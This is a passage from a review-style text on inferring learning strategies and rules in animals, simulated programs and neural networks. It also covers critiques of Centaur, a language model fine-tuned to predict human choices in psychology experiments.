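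Like Liebana and colleagues, Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found that a mouse's early bias predicts which side it will later rely on, though the correlation was 0.42, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. Unlike Liebana and colleagues, they did not find that the early bias predicted the later bias, and neither did the study of more than 100 mice. The difference may be partly because Pan-Vazquez and colleagues had no blank trials and had to estimate each mouse's bias from its answers to visible patterns.

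### A fruit fly's first choice

Early experience can also matter in animals that are genetically almost identical. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested 64 fruit flies from each of 88 wild-type genetic lines. Each fly walked around a small Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. Half of the flies got a mild shock to the feet whenever they were in the green arm, and the rest got none. Over 20 minutes, the flies that could be shocked spent 23.3% of the time in the green arm, and the others spent 29.9%.

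A fly that happened to be in the green arm when the task began got a shock immediately, while one in a blue arm got its first shock only when it entered the green one. The starting arm soon stopped mattering in flies that never got shocks, but it continued to affect how shocked flies divided their time over their first 50 choices. This effect was largest in flies that learned well despite an initial preference for green. Manna and colleagues compare this to the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference grows into a large one.

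They also simulated the flies with one factor removed at a time. Removing learning worsened the fit much less than removing the individual differences flies already had when the task began, so learning seems to add to individuality in this task without being its main source. But the simulations without learning failed to reproduce how several kinds of behaviour changed over time.

The starting arm was not randomly assigned, because it depended partly on a fly's genes and preferences. Manna and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing flies with similar colour preferences. They also considered whether the flies might differ only in how strongly they react to shocks, but a fly's change in speed after the shocks began did not predict how well it avoided the green arm. We also don't know whether the differences last longer than 20 minutes. In the reviews published with *Learning is a fundamental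 source of individuality*, one reviewer wrote that following the flies for longer would strengthen the evidence for individuality in the strict sense.

### Luck, biology and feedback

Liebana et al. and Manna et al. both describe a feedback loop in which an animal's early choices affect what it experiences, and therefore what it learns and chooses next. A mouse that keeps answering "right" has few chances to find out that "left" is correct when a pattern appears on the left. Pan-Vazquez et al. put more weight on a difference in the brain that exists before the animal makes any choices in the task.

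These explanations are compatible. The early dopamine responses predicted how much a mouse would use a pattern but not the mouse's bias, so dopamine and bias may affect learning separately. An inborn preference could also start a feedback loop that chance rewards then strengthen or weaken.

Liebana and colleagues emphasise that they could predict a mouse's strategy weeks ahead, while Manna and colleagues think learned behaviour in natural settings is probably unpredictable. But the mouse predictions use several days of behaviour, by which time some of the chance events have already happened. Manna and colleagues' computer model could identify a fly's genetic line from its behaviour in only 3.4% of cases, against 1.1% by guessing. Someone who knew only a mouse's genes might do no better at predicting its strategy.

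A more direct test would create the early differences at random. For the first few days, researchers could reward some mice for answering "right" to blank screens and others for answering "left". If an early bias causes the later strategy, the first group should tend to become right-associating and the second left-associating. With flies, a computer could randomly make the arm the fly is in green or blue when the task begins.

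## Simulated learners whose inner workings are known

Researchers can't directly check which strategy a mouse used or what rule it learned by, but they know both when they simulate a learner. In model recovery, researchers use this knowledge to test an analysis on a handful of candidate models. Simulations can also show how many strategies would solve a task and how many of those we could tell apart. Simulated learners' records can be as long and clean as we like, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on animals.

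### Every small program for one task

*A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) considers an animal that repeatedly chooses between two ports. One port gives a reward with a probability of 55% and the other with a probability of 5%. On each choice, there is a 5% chance that these probabilities swap.

Instead of proposing a few strategies, Ma and Hermundstad listed every program with up to five internal states. Each state specifies which port to choose, which state to go to after a reward, and which to go to after no reward. The states are the program's only memory. Here is an example with four states, which we can call Patient:

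| State | Choice | Next state after a reward | Next state after no reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Left | L1 | L2 |
| L2 | Left | L1 | R2 |
| R2 | Right | R1 | L2 |
| R1 | Right | R1 | R2 |

If Patient starts in L1, it might make these choices:

| Choice number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | L1 | L1 | L2 | R2 | L2 | R2 | R1 |
| Port | Left | Left | Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |
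| Reward | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

After a reward, Patient stays at the same port through one failure and switches after the second. If its first choice at the new port fails, it switches back immediately. Win-stay, lose-switch, the simplest sensible program, has only two states and switches after every failure, so it would have chosen the right-hand port on choice 3. With these ports, Patient is rewarded on about 43% of choices, compared with 38% for win-stay, lose-switch and 30% for a learner that chooses at random.

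There are 312.5 million ways to fill in such a table with five states, but most of the resulting programs duplicate another or contain states they can never return to. After removing these, Ma and Hermundstad had 268,536 programs with two to five states, of which 4,230 beat win-stay, lose-switch.

Only 58 of the 4,230 programs approximate Bayesian reasoning, which here means keeping a running probability that the left port is the better one and updating it after each outcome. Patient does roughly this, since its states can be ordered from confidence in the left port to confidence in the right, and each outcome moves it in the direction the evidence points. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would be more patient. After a long run of wins at one port, it would leave only after four failures in a row. In the other 4,172 programs, no ordering of the states can be read as growing confidence in one port.

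Researchers who compared only win-stay, lose-switch with Bayesian models would therefore leave out nearly all the strategies that work. But the count depends on the task. Ma and Hermundstad chose settings that leave a wide gap in performance between win-stay, lose-switch and the best possible strategy. If the ports swapped much more often, the gap would shrink and few programs would perform between the two. The count also does not show that animals use these programs. In 2024 the team was still designing experiments to find out, according to *New research shows why you don’t need to be perfect* (2024), an article from their institute, Janelia.

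### Telling the programs apart

We can make a new program, Two Tries, by changing two entries in Patient's table so that, after no reward, L2 leads to R1 and R2 leads to L1. Two Tries always gives a port two chances. It wins on about 42% of choices, almost as often as Patient. The two programs first choose differently when the first choice at a new port goes unrewarded. In the example above, Patient goes back to the left on choice 5, while Two Tries stays on the right.

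To see how often such differences would show, Ma and Hermundstad calculated how likely each program is to produce each of the more than a million possible sequences of ten choices and outcomes. They then calculated how likely someone who saw one sequence would be to attribute it to the right program. They compared the 4,230 good programs and 262 others that link them. By their criterion, 561 programs were both distinguishable from the rest and unlike Bayesian reasoning in their behaviour, while 3,840 were not distinguishable.

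The cut-off for "distinguishable" was only a 1.6% chance of picking the right program. That is about 70 times better than guessing among nearly 4,500 programs, but the pick would still usually be wrong.

Ten choices are a short record, though. Ma and Hermundstad had already removed programs that would always behave identically, and the remaining programs have at most five states and can get from any state to any other, so they meet the conditions of Moore's theorem about black boxes. The underdetermination is therefore transient, because we could identify any of these programs with well-chosen rewards and enough choices.

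These programs never make mistakes, so a single choice that contradicts a program rules it out. An animal's strategy is harder to identify because animals sometimes make mistakes. Ruling out a strategy then takes many contradictory choices, and the animal may change its strategy while we collect them.

Such a change may also be hard to see. Ma and Hermundstad linked programs that differ by one entry in the table, matching each program where possible with one that behaves similarly. Only 28 of the nearly 4,500 links joined programs that behaved substantially differently. Ma and Hermundstad suggest that an animal could alter its strategy in many small steps with little visible effect, until one more step abruptly changed its behaviour.

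### Networks trained on the same task

Because researchers cannot list every neural network that solves a task, they can instead train many networks from different random starting connections and compare them. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives a Ready pulse and, 20 to 50 time steps later, a Set pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing a Go pulse.

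Networks that did this equally well worked differently inside. In one, the Ready pulse started something like a countdown to Go. The Set pulse then moved the network back to an earlier point in the same countdown, so that the remaining time matched the interval. Another network repeated a cycle of activity while it waited for Set, then used a separate sequence to time the Go pulse.

A probe test can distinguish these two networks. If the Set pulse comes much later than it did in training, the first network's countdown runs out and it produces Go before Set, while the second network is still going round its cycle. Turner and colleagues found that the networks for each task fell into a handful of types, and that a network's type could be partly predicted from its internal activity on ordinary trials.

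In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured this variety in 3,400 networks. They compared the networks' connections, how their internal activity changed over time, and their behaviour on trials longer than those in training. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures, and so were networks trained with a penalty that favours simpler connections. A researcher modelling differences between individual animals might therefore choose smaller networks, while one looking for a shared mechanism might choose larger ones.

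A single trained network is weak evidence about how an animal performs the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, and recommends checking many training runs before treating a feature as part of the mechanism.

### Same output, different learning

A late Set pulse works as a probe because the networks respond to it differently. Two networks can also give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. The simplest example is a linear network with two layers. It multiplies its input x by the connections W₁, and then multiplies the result by the connections W₂:

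y = W₂W₁x

Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. The functions f and f⁻¹ cancel in the same way in Anderson's argument about mental images.

Suppose each layer has one connection. In a network called Even, W₁ and W₂ are both 1. In another, called Lopsided, W₁ is 4 and W₂ is 0.25. The product W₁W₂ is 1 in both networks, so both return their input. We train them to turn an input of 1 into an output of 2. They learn by the same rule as the two-layer model of the mice, so each connection changes by ηδ times the other connection, where δ is the target minus the current output and the learning rate η is 0.01.

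| Network | W₁ and W₂ at the start | Output before training | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Lopsided | 4 and 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.59 |

A small training step changes the output by about η(W₁² + W₂²)δ. The sum of squares is 2 for Even and about 16 for Lopsided, so Lopsided learns about eight times as fast at first. No test of the networks' outputs before this further training could have shown the difference.

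However, it cannot distinguish Lopsided from a network that starts with W₁ = 0.25 and W₂ = 4, which has the same sum of squares and produces the same output throughout training. We also need to know something about the learning rule, because with a learning rate of 0.08, Even's first step would take its output to 1.17, almost the same as Lopsided's.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, found the same effect in recurrent networks. They studied simple linear ones in which ten numbers determine both the output and the course of learning. Four of these numbers fix the output, and the other six affect only how the network learns, much as W₁² + W₂² does in the two-layer example.

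Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible numbers and different hidden ones. The networks had identical internal activity and outputs, and adding noise to their inputs did not reveal a difference between them. When they were both trained on a new task, one got stuck on a plateau for a while and the other did not. Ger and Barak suggest that watching an animal learn something new could reveal differences in its brain that recordings of its current behaviour miss.

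In nonlinear networks, three of the six numbers that are hidden in linear networks affect the output, so testing the finished network could reveal some of the information that only training reveals in a linear network. The numbers that remain hidden can preserve traces of earlier training. Ger and Barak took pairs of identical networks, trained the two networks in each pair on different tasks, and then trained both on the same final task. Once they added a little noise to the numbers, they could tell from the hidden numbers, but not from the visible ones, which task a network had learned first.

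Such hidden differences may be smaller in brains, because strong connections use more energy. If training also penalises W₁² + W₂², Lopsided will drift towards Even, which produces the same output with about an eighth of the penalty. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) point out in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a linear network's function determines its configuration when connection strength is penalised. They argue that a few such biological limits may greatly narrow down how a brain could solve a task, but they call their thesis "a long way from substantiated".

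### Identifying a learning rule from inside

Even and Lopsided learn by the same rule. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested whether records of learning can reveal the rule, using 1,056 networks trained with four different rules. Most of the networks learned to recognise pictures or spoken words.

Two of the rules were versions of backpropagation, which sends the error backwards through a network's own connections to work out how each contributed to it. They differ mainly in how they set the size of each change to a connection. The other two rules, feedback alignment and information alignment, send the error back through a separate set of connections, which may be more realistic for a brain.

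Nayebi and colleagues took 21 snapshots of each network during training. They measured the strength of the network's connections, the activity of its units, and how much each layer's output changed when its input changed. They then trained a classifier to identify the learning rule from summaries of these measurements, such as averages and variances, and tested it on examples left out of its training.

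The best classifier rarely misidentified the learning rule, whereas guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of its errors were between the two versions of backpropagation. It did almost as well on types of network absent from its training data. It also distinguished backpropagation from information alignment in networks that reached similar accuracy on the same pictures, so it was not relying only on how well the networks had learned.

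The method worked less well in several conditions:

- The classifier had trouble with new kinds of task, especially when it had to generalise from tasks with labelled answers to one without them.
- Snapshots taken close together were less useful than the same number spread over training. A classifier that had seen only one third of the training period did worse on the other two.
- Measurements of connection strength became unreliable with even a little noise. The activity of a few hundred units held up much better.

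When Nayebi and colleagues averaged each measurement over all of training, which removed the order of events, accuracy usually fell. But the best classifier lost little accuracy when it used connection strengths, so the typical size of the connections helps identify a rule even without information about how they change over time.

A classifier also has to learn from examples with known answers, and we do not know any animal's learning rule. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) raise this objection in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*. A classifier trained on only four rules will also assign one of the four to every learner, including a learner that uses a fifth.

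Portes and colleagues instead predicted how neural activity should change under two learning rules. They simulated an experiment in which a monkey moves a cursor with its brain activity. The experimenters decide how each neuron affects the cursor, so they know this mapping exactly, but the monkey's brain can only approximate it.

Suppose that only neuron 1 moves the cursor to the right, but according to the brain's mapping, neurons 1 and 2 both do. Suppose also that the cursor stops too far to the left. A supervised learner, which uses its mapping to decide what to correct, increases the activity of both neurons. A reinforcement learner relies on trial and error. Random changes in neuron 2 don't affect the learner's reward, so on average it increases only neuron 1's activity.

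In the simulations, Portes and colleagues could usually tell which rule a network had used by comparing the change in its activity with the change each rule predicted. They could also estimate the learner's mapping using its activity from before they changed how the neurons moved the cursor.

The method fails when the two rules predict nearly the same change. If the learner's mapping is almost perfect, a supervised learner will also change only neuron 1. If the noise in the two neurons always rises and falls together, trial and error cannot separate their effects, and a reinforcement learner will increase both. In the simulations, supervised learners were hard to identify when the noise was restricted in this way, and reinforcement learners were when strong feedback about the cursor's position dominated their activity.

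### Identifying a learning rule from choices

Both of these methods use recordings from inside the learner, whereas Zoe Ashwood and colleagues tried to infer learning rules from choices alone in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020). Their model estimates how a rat's or mouse's tendencies change from trial to trial, and divides each change into a part that a learning rule predicts and a part that is noise. They tested the method on simulated choices before applying it to animals.

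A standard learning rule that strengthens rewarded choices accounted for only 30% of the change in mice's behaviour on average. When Ashwood and colleagues added baselines, which let an outcome count as better or worse than a reference level, the rule accounted for 92%. This is good evidence against the simpler rule but weaker evidence for the improved one, because a flexible rule can also fit the effects of a process the model leaves out, such as a tendency to repeat choices.

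In *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (2026), people predicted whether something would be heavy or light, and the researchers used a model to estimate how fast they learned. The researchers ran a recovery test of this method by simulating answers with known learning rates and fitting the same model to them. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the true rates and were off by about 0.1 on average. So the method can estimate a learning rate fairly well if people learn by the rule the model assumes, but this test does not show whether they do.

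The conclusion can also depend on what is measured. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes a simulated fly that learned about odours by one of two rules. One rule depended on timing, and the other could only weaken connections. The fly could relearn under both rules according to the planned test, which used the direction of each change in its responses. Judged by the size of the changes, it relearned only under the timing rule.

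### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Much of this variety arises because the tasks are simple. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024), Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions, so two systems that both succeed are more likely to work in the same way, which they call the contravariance principle. For example, a child could memorise Ada's hundred sums, but one who can do all million sums from 0 + 0 to 999 + 999 almost certainly calculates them.

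Huang and colleagues tested the principle by making their tasks harder. They gave networks several copies of a problem at once, made them remember something for longer, or asked for an additional answer. Networks trained on the harder versions had more similar internal activity over time, as the principle predicts, and they behaved more alike on trials longer than those in training. But their connections were less alike, contrary to the principle.

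These networks all had the same basic design and learned by the same method, so their results may have agreed partly because training favours certain solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) supports this possibility. The researchers trained networks one after another on standard tasks, with a penalty for activity that resembled that of earlier networks. This produced solutions that ordinary training misses, some of which worked better under difficult new conditions. An animal that learns differently from these networks might find one of the solutions they rarely reach.

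The small programs support Cao and Yamins in one respect. According to Janelia, the best programs all did essentially the same thing as the optimal strategy, and variety appeared only when the researchers accepted somewhat lower scores. But this result depends on limiting the programs' memory. As Ma and Hermundstad allowed more states, the share of good programs that were Bayesian shrank rapidly. The contravariance principle likewise compares solutions of a fixed size, and a brain has a lot of room for alternatives.

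Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for some kinds of neural network. They measure how hard a task is for a layer by the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs to perform it. A nonlinear unit might, for example, pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Two networks match at their final layer if a linear formula converts one network's activity there into the other's. When they do, and neither network has redundant units, their earlier layers also match, down to the individual units, with rare exceptions.

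The proof does not show that brains meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi write that researchers still need to find out whether brains and trained networks are free of redundant units, and whether learning tends to lead to the exceptions. They nevertheless advise neuroscientists to use harder and more natural tasks. With such tasks, however, we can no longer list the alternatives. Even for the two ports, Ma and Hermundstad found it difficult to list the programs with six states and infeasible to list those with seven.

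For units that block negative signals, the theorem also allows matching units to differ in scale. A unit with Lopsided's connections (4 incoming, 0.25 outgoing) therefore matches one with Even's (both 1), although the two units would still learn at different speeds.

A hard task may not reveal the learning rule either. Nayebi and colleagues' networks learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories about equally well by backpropagation and by information alignment, and telling the two rules apart required measurements from inside the networks.

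## Neural networks proposed as models of human thinking

Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. If so, a single system that predicts people's choices in many different experiments might have to work somewhat as people do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a system, called Centaur. Critics reply that it may predict people's choices well without thinking as people do.

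Centaur is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Binz and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people. Each text covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama, which means they trained it further, to predict the choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

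### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Standard cognitive models |
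| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a magic carpet story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing between three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the standard models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments compared. The last three rows are tests on new tasks. Centaur's training included the two-step task with a spaceship story, but not with a magic carpet story. It included choices between two slot machines and among four or more, but not among three. It included no logic questions.

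Researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, but in this comparison each standard model had a single set of parameter values for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the standard models at a disadvantage. Centaur, by contrast, can use a person's earlier choices to adjust its predictions to that person.

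Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices. With two slot machines, it scored about as well as people (54.1 against 52.8). On the two-step task, some of its simulated players looked like planners, some like model-free learners and some like a mixture of the two, as human players do. This is weak evidence that Centaur plans, because fixed rules can produce choices that look like planning in that task.

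Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can put into words. They do not call it a theory of the mind, but they think the next step is to turn it into one.

### Predicting choices without the task

People's choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task, such as repeating the last answer or alternating between two. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage over standard models comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat standard models even without a description of the task, and that on other tasks it did worse than standard models when they removed the person's earlier choices.

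Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well:

- When they removed the instructions but kept the record of the session, Centaur still beat the standard models on all four tasks.
- When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, it again beat them on all four.
- When they removed everything except the person's choices, it beat them on two.

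Centaur always did better with the original text than when Liu and Ding had removed parts of it, so it was using some of what they removed. They still conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions.

The command to answer "J" is a poor test of understanding. The rest of the text showed a person who did not always answer "J", so a good predictor of that person should ignore the command. Removing the instructions also leaves plenty of clues in the text. In one task, people decided whether to plant trees, and the record showed how many points they would have earned by planting a tree they had rejected. The result with choices alone is a more serious problem for Centaur, because it shows that in some tasks a model can beat the standard models without any information about what people were choosing between.

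### Smaller models and missing information

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on more tasks. They fine-tuned 14 language models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. They then removed different parts of the text and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

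Share kept = (guessing score − score with parts removed) / (guessing score − score with full text)

For example, if guessing scores 0.69, and a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, it keeps 0.21/0.25, or 84%, of its advantage. These are the averages for eight of the models over 27 experiments:

| Text given to the model | Share of advantage kept |
| --- | --- |
| Full text | 100% |
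| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague words in place of what people saw and the results of their choices | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and the person's choices | −26% |

In the third condition, the text might mention "a shape" instead of a small white triangle, or "some points" instead of 50. The negative figures mean the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet confirm that removing instructions worsens the models' performance only slightly, but they conclude that the models rely heavily on what people saw and what happened after each choice.

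This is good evidence that the models use that information, but it does not show how much they could have predicted without it. A model does worse than guessing when it assigns high probability to the wrong choices, and the strange wording may have caused such errors in models that had never seen it in training. Researchers could train new models on the reduced text to find out how much can be predicted from people's choices alone. Oh and Gobet ran this test on their own models, not on Centaur.

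In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. This barely changed the model's predictions when people were picking the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, where the order does not matter, but it did change them when each new offer depended on the person's previous answer. A model that relied on the order of choices in every task would not show this difference. However, Oh and Gobet tried only one task of each kind.

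The smaller models also show how little a good fit reveals about a mechanism. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new people's behaviour in familiar experiments as well as a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur did. Size mattered more in 18 unfamiliar experiments, where the eight main models scored from 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 in the familiar ones.

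### When Centaur has to choose for itself

A model that predicts a person's choices well may do badly when it has to learn from its own choices. The habit-like process that Collins studied is one example. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both on predicting people's choices and on learning from its own.

In one task, one of two slot machines paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated value learner better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched machines. A model can predict a player who usually repeats choices well by copying the player's last choice, but it can get stuck if it copies its own last choice when playing.

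Namazova and colleagues also used a task in which people have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to benefit from what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a standard model, but when it made its own choices, it did not explore more with six. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored about as much as people in the same task. Both findings could be right, since a model can explore as much as people on average without adjusting to the number of choices left.

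The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training. People have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as matching them by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur predicted their choices less well than a standard model did. When it sorted cards itself, it both kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

### Abilities that people lack

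Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the basic limits of the human mind and therefore behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in their tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's.

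A person in a memory experiment has to remember a list after it disappears, but Centaur's input still contains the list. Centaur can learn how often people forget, and imitate their mistakes, without forgetting anything itself.

Centaur also has no built-in account of how long a thought takes. Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions of their choices are less certain, and that this uncertainty predicts response times better than the standard models do. But the predicted times come from a separate equation. Pylyshyn preferred theories whose predicted times follow from the steps in the process they describe.

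Centaur's developers have said little in public about these tests. When Centaur came out, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that it did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but could serve as a benchmark for new theories. His comment addresses the complaint about theory, but not the later results on instructions and simulated choices. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the developers did not reply to its questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication.

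### Looking inside the models

Centaur's internal activity could provide evidence beyond its choices. Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task better from Centaur's internal activity than from Llama's. They had trained Centaur only on choices, not on brain scans.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models without Centaur's fine-tuning could also match brain activity closely. When such models could look up a description of the two-step task, they predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did in some comparisons. So neither kind of match is good evidence that fine-tuning made Centaur think more like a person. Two systems may also have similar internal activity because they received similar information about the task, even if they process it differently.

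In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted one language model's internal features into 270 groups according to which tasks activated them. Changing a group's activity tended to change the model's output in the way the group's apparent function suggested. They then looked for signs of strategies inside language models that were simulating human decisions, and used these signs to revise standard models of human decision-making. The revised models predicted new choices better than the standard ones.

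The experiments on the groups are evidence about how the language model works. The evidence about people is still behavioural fit, because a strategy found in a language model may suggest a better model of people even if people don't use that strategy.

### Predicting people or explaining them

If the aim is only to predict what people do, it may not matter how a model makes its predictions. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins without simulating how they fold. A similar model of people could help researchers choose between experimental designs before recruiting anyone, as long as it behaved like a person when it made its own choices.

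Accurate predictions can also help researchers find better explanations. Binz and colleagues studied people choosing between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the explanation that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better), so it missed a predictable part of people's choices.

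The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, in which people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A model that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability, instead of using reliability only to break ties, had an AIC of 71.7. People can understand this model, which was not in the original comparison. The researchers revised it after seeing the choices, so it would be more convincing if it also predicted new people's choices.

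Oh and Gobet also think such models are most useful for showing how much a theory could improve. They call the best achievable prediction a noise ceiling. A fine-tuned model can show that predictions at least as good as its own are possible, but a better model might raise the estimate of the ceiling. Eckstein and colleagues used unrestricted networks in a similar way to find what models of reward learning had missed.

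Researchers who aim to explain people want to know the process behind their behaviour. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind must rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that result just as easily if it were in the data. Roberts and Pashler made the same point about theories that can fit any plausible result.

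Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has about 7,000 times as many parameters as choices to learn from. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because fine-tuning changed only about ten parameters per choice, and Centaur also predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. A better reason to doubt that Centaur models human thinking is that it could predict those choices even if its mechanism did not resemble the one people use.

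Predicting behaviour and explaining it are harder to separate when conditions change. Someone who wants to predict how people will respond to new instructions, or after a brain injury, cannot rely on patterns from familiar experiments. An accurate account of the process that produces the behaviour should help. But a theory that explains behaviour in one simple task may also fail in others, so testing predictions across many tasks is useful for both aims.

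Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, recommend building models around a theory and testing them in increasingly realistic settings. They describe research on how people who have learned a route to one place find their way to another nearby. In small simulated worlds, storing expectations about future visits, as in the model by Geerts and colleagues, can look just like planning. In a larger world, stored expectations allow quick choices but not detours to nearby objects, while planning allows detours but is slow. People made these detours quickly, which suggested that they rehearse possible detours in advance and store the results.

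### Comparing answers object by object

Total scores can hide differences between strategies in neural networks, just as they can in people. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested language models on a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy". People see one to five shapes at a time, decide which are wudsy and are then told the answers. The rule might be "blue", "blue or small but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in the set".

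Suppose the rule is "blue or small but not both", and two invented learners follow simpler rules:

| Object | Correct answer | Learner who follows "blue" | Learner who follows "small" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small blue circle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large blue circle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small red circle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large red circle | No | No | No |

Both learners get half of the objects right, the average score for guessing. Their answers to individual objects show that they use different rules.

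Loo and colleagues therefore treat a model's success as only the first step, and then ask whether it succeeds in the way people do. They compared language models with Bayesian models, which build candidate rules from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not", then use the evidence to calculate which rules are most likely. The Bayesian models had given the best account of people's answers on this task. In four experiments, the language models fitted people's answers at least as well, although nobody had built logical rules into them.

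The two kinds of model also made different predictions about which rules people infer. Loo and colleagues conclude that the language models probably do not just carry out the Bayesian process in another form, and may embody a new theory of how people think about logic. Someone would still have to work out what that theory is. The differing predictions suggest where to look for evidence that would favour one account over the other.

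### Rules, exceptions and the order of lessons

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people and networks throughout learning. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in three features (body pattern, antennae and wings), each with two versions, which makes eight different bugs. One feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions.

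Everyone had 240 practice trials with feedback. Some people saw no exceptions at first and then more and more, some saw many at first and then fewer, and some saw a steady mixture. The researchers also trained 207 small neural networks, each on the exact sequence of trials that one person had seen. Each network adjusted its connections after every trial.

Rubruck and colleagues compared each learner's answers with ten possible strategies. Halfway through training on the steady mixture, 48% of people were following the simple rule and 25% had also learned the exceptions. These were the results of a final test without feedback:

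| Order of training | People who had learned the rule and exceptions | Networks that had | People who followed only the rule | Networks that did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions later | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Steady mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions earlier | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The order of training affected people and networks in the same direction. Its effect on how many learned the exceptions was larger in people, while its effect on how many followed only the rule was slightly larger in networks. The strategies attributed to people are also somewhat uncertain, because each person gave only 16 test answers.

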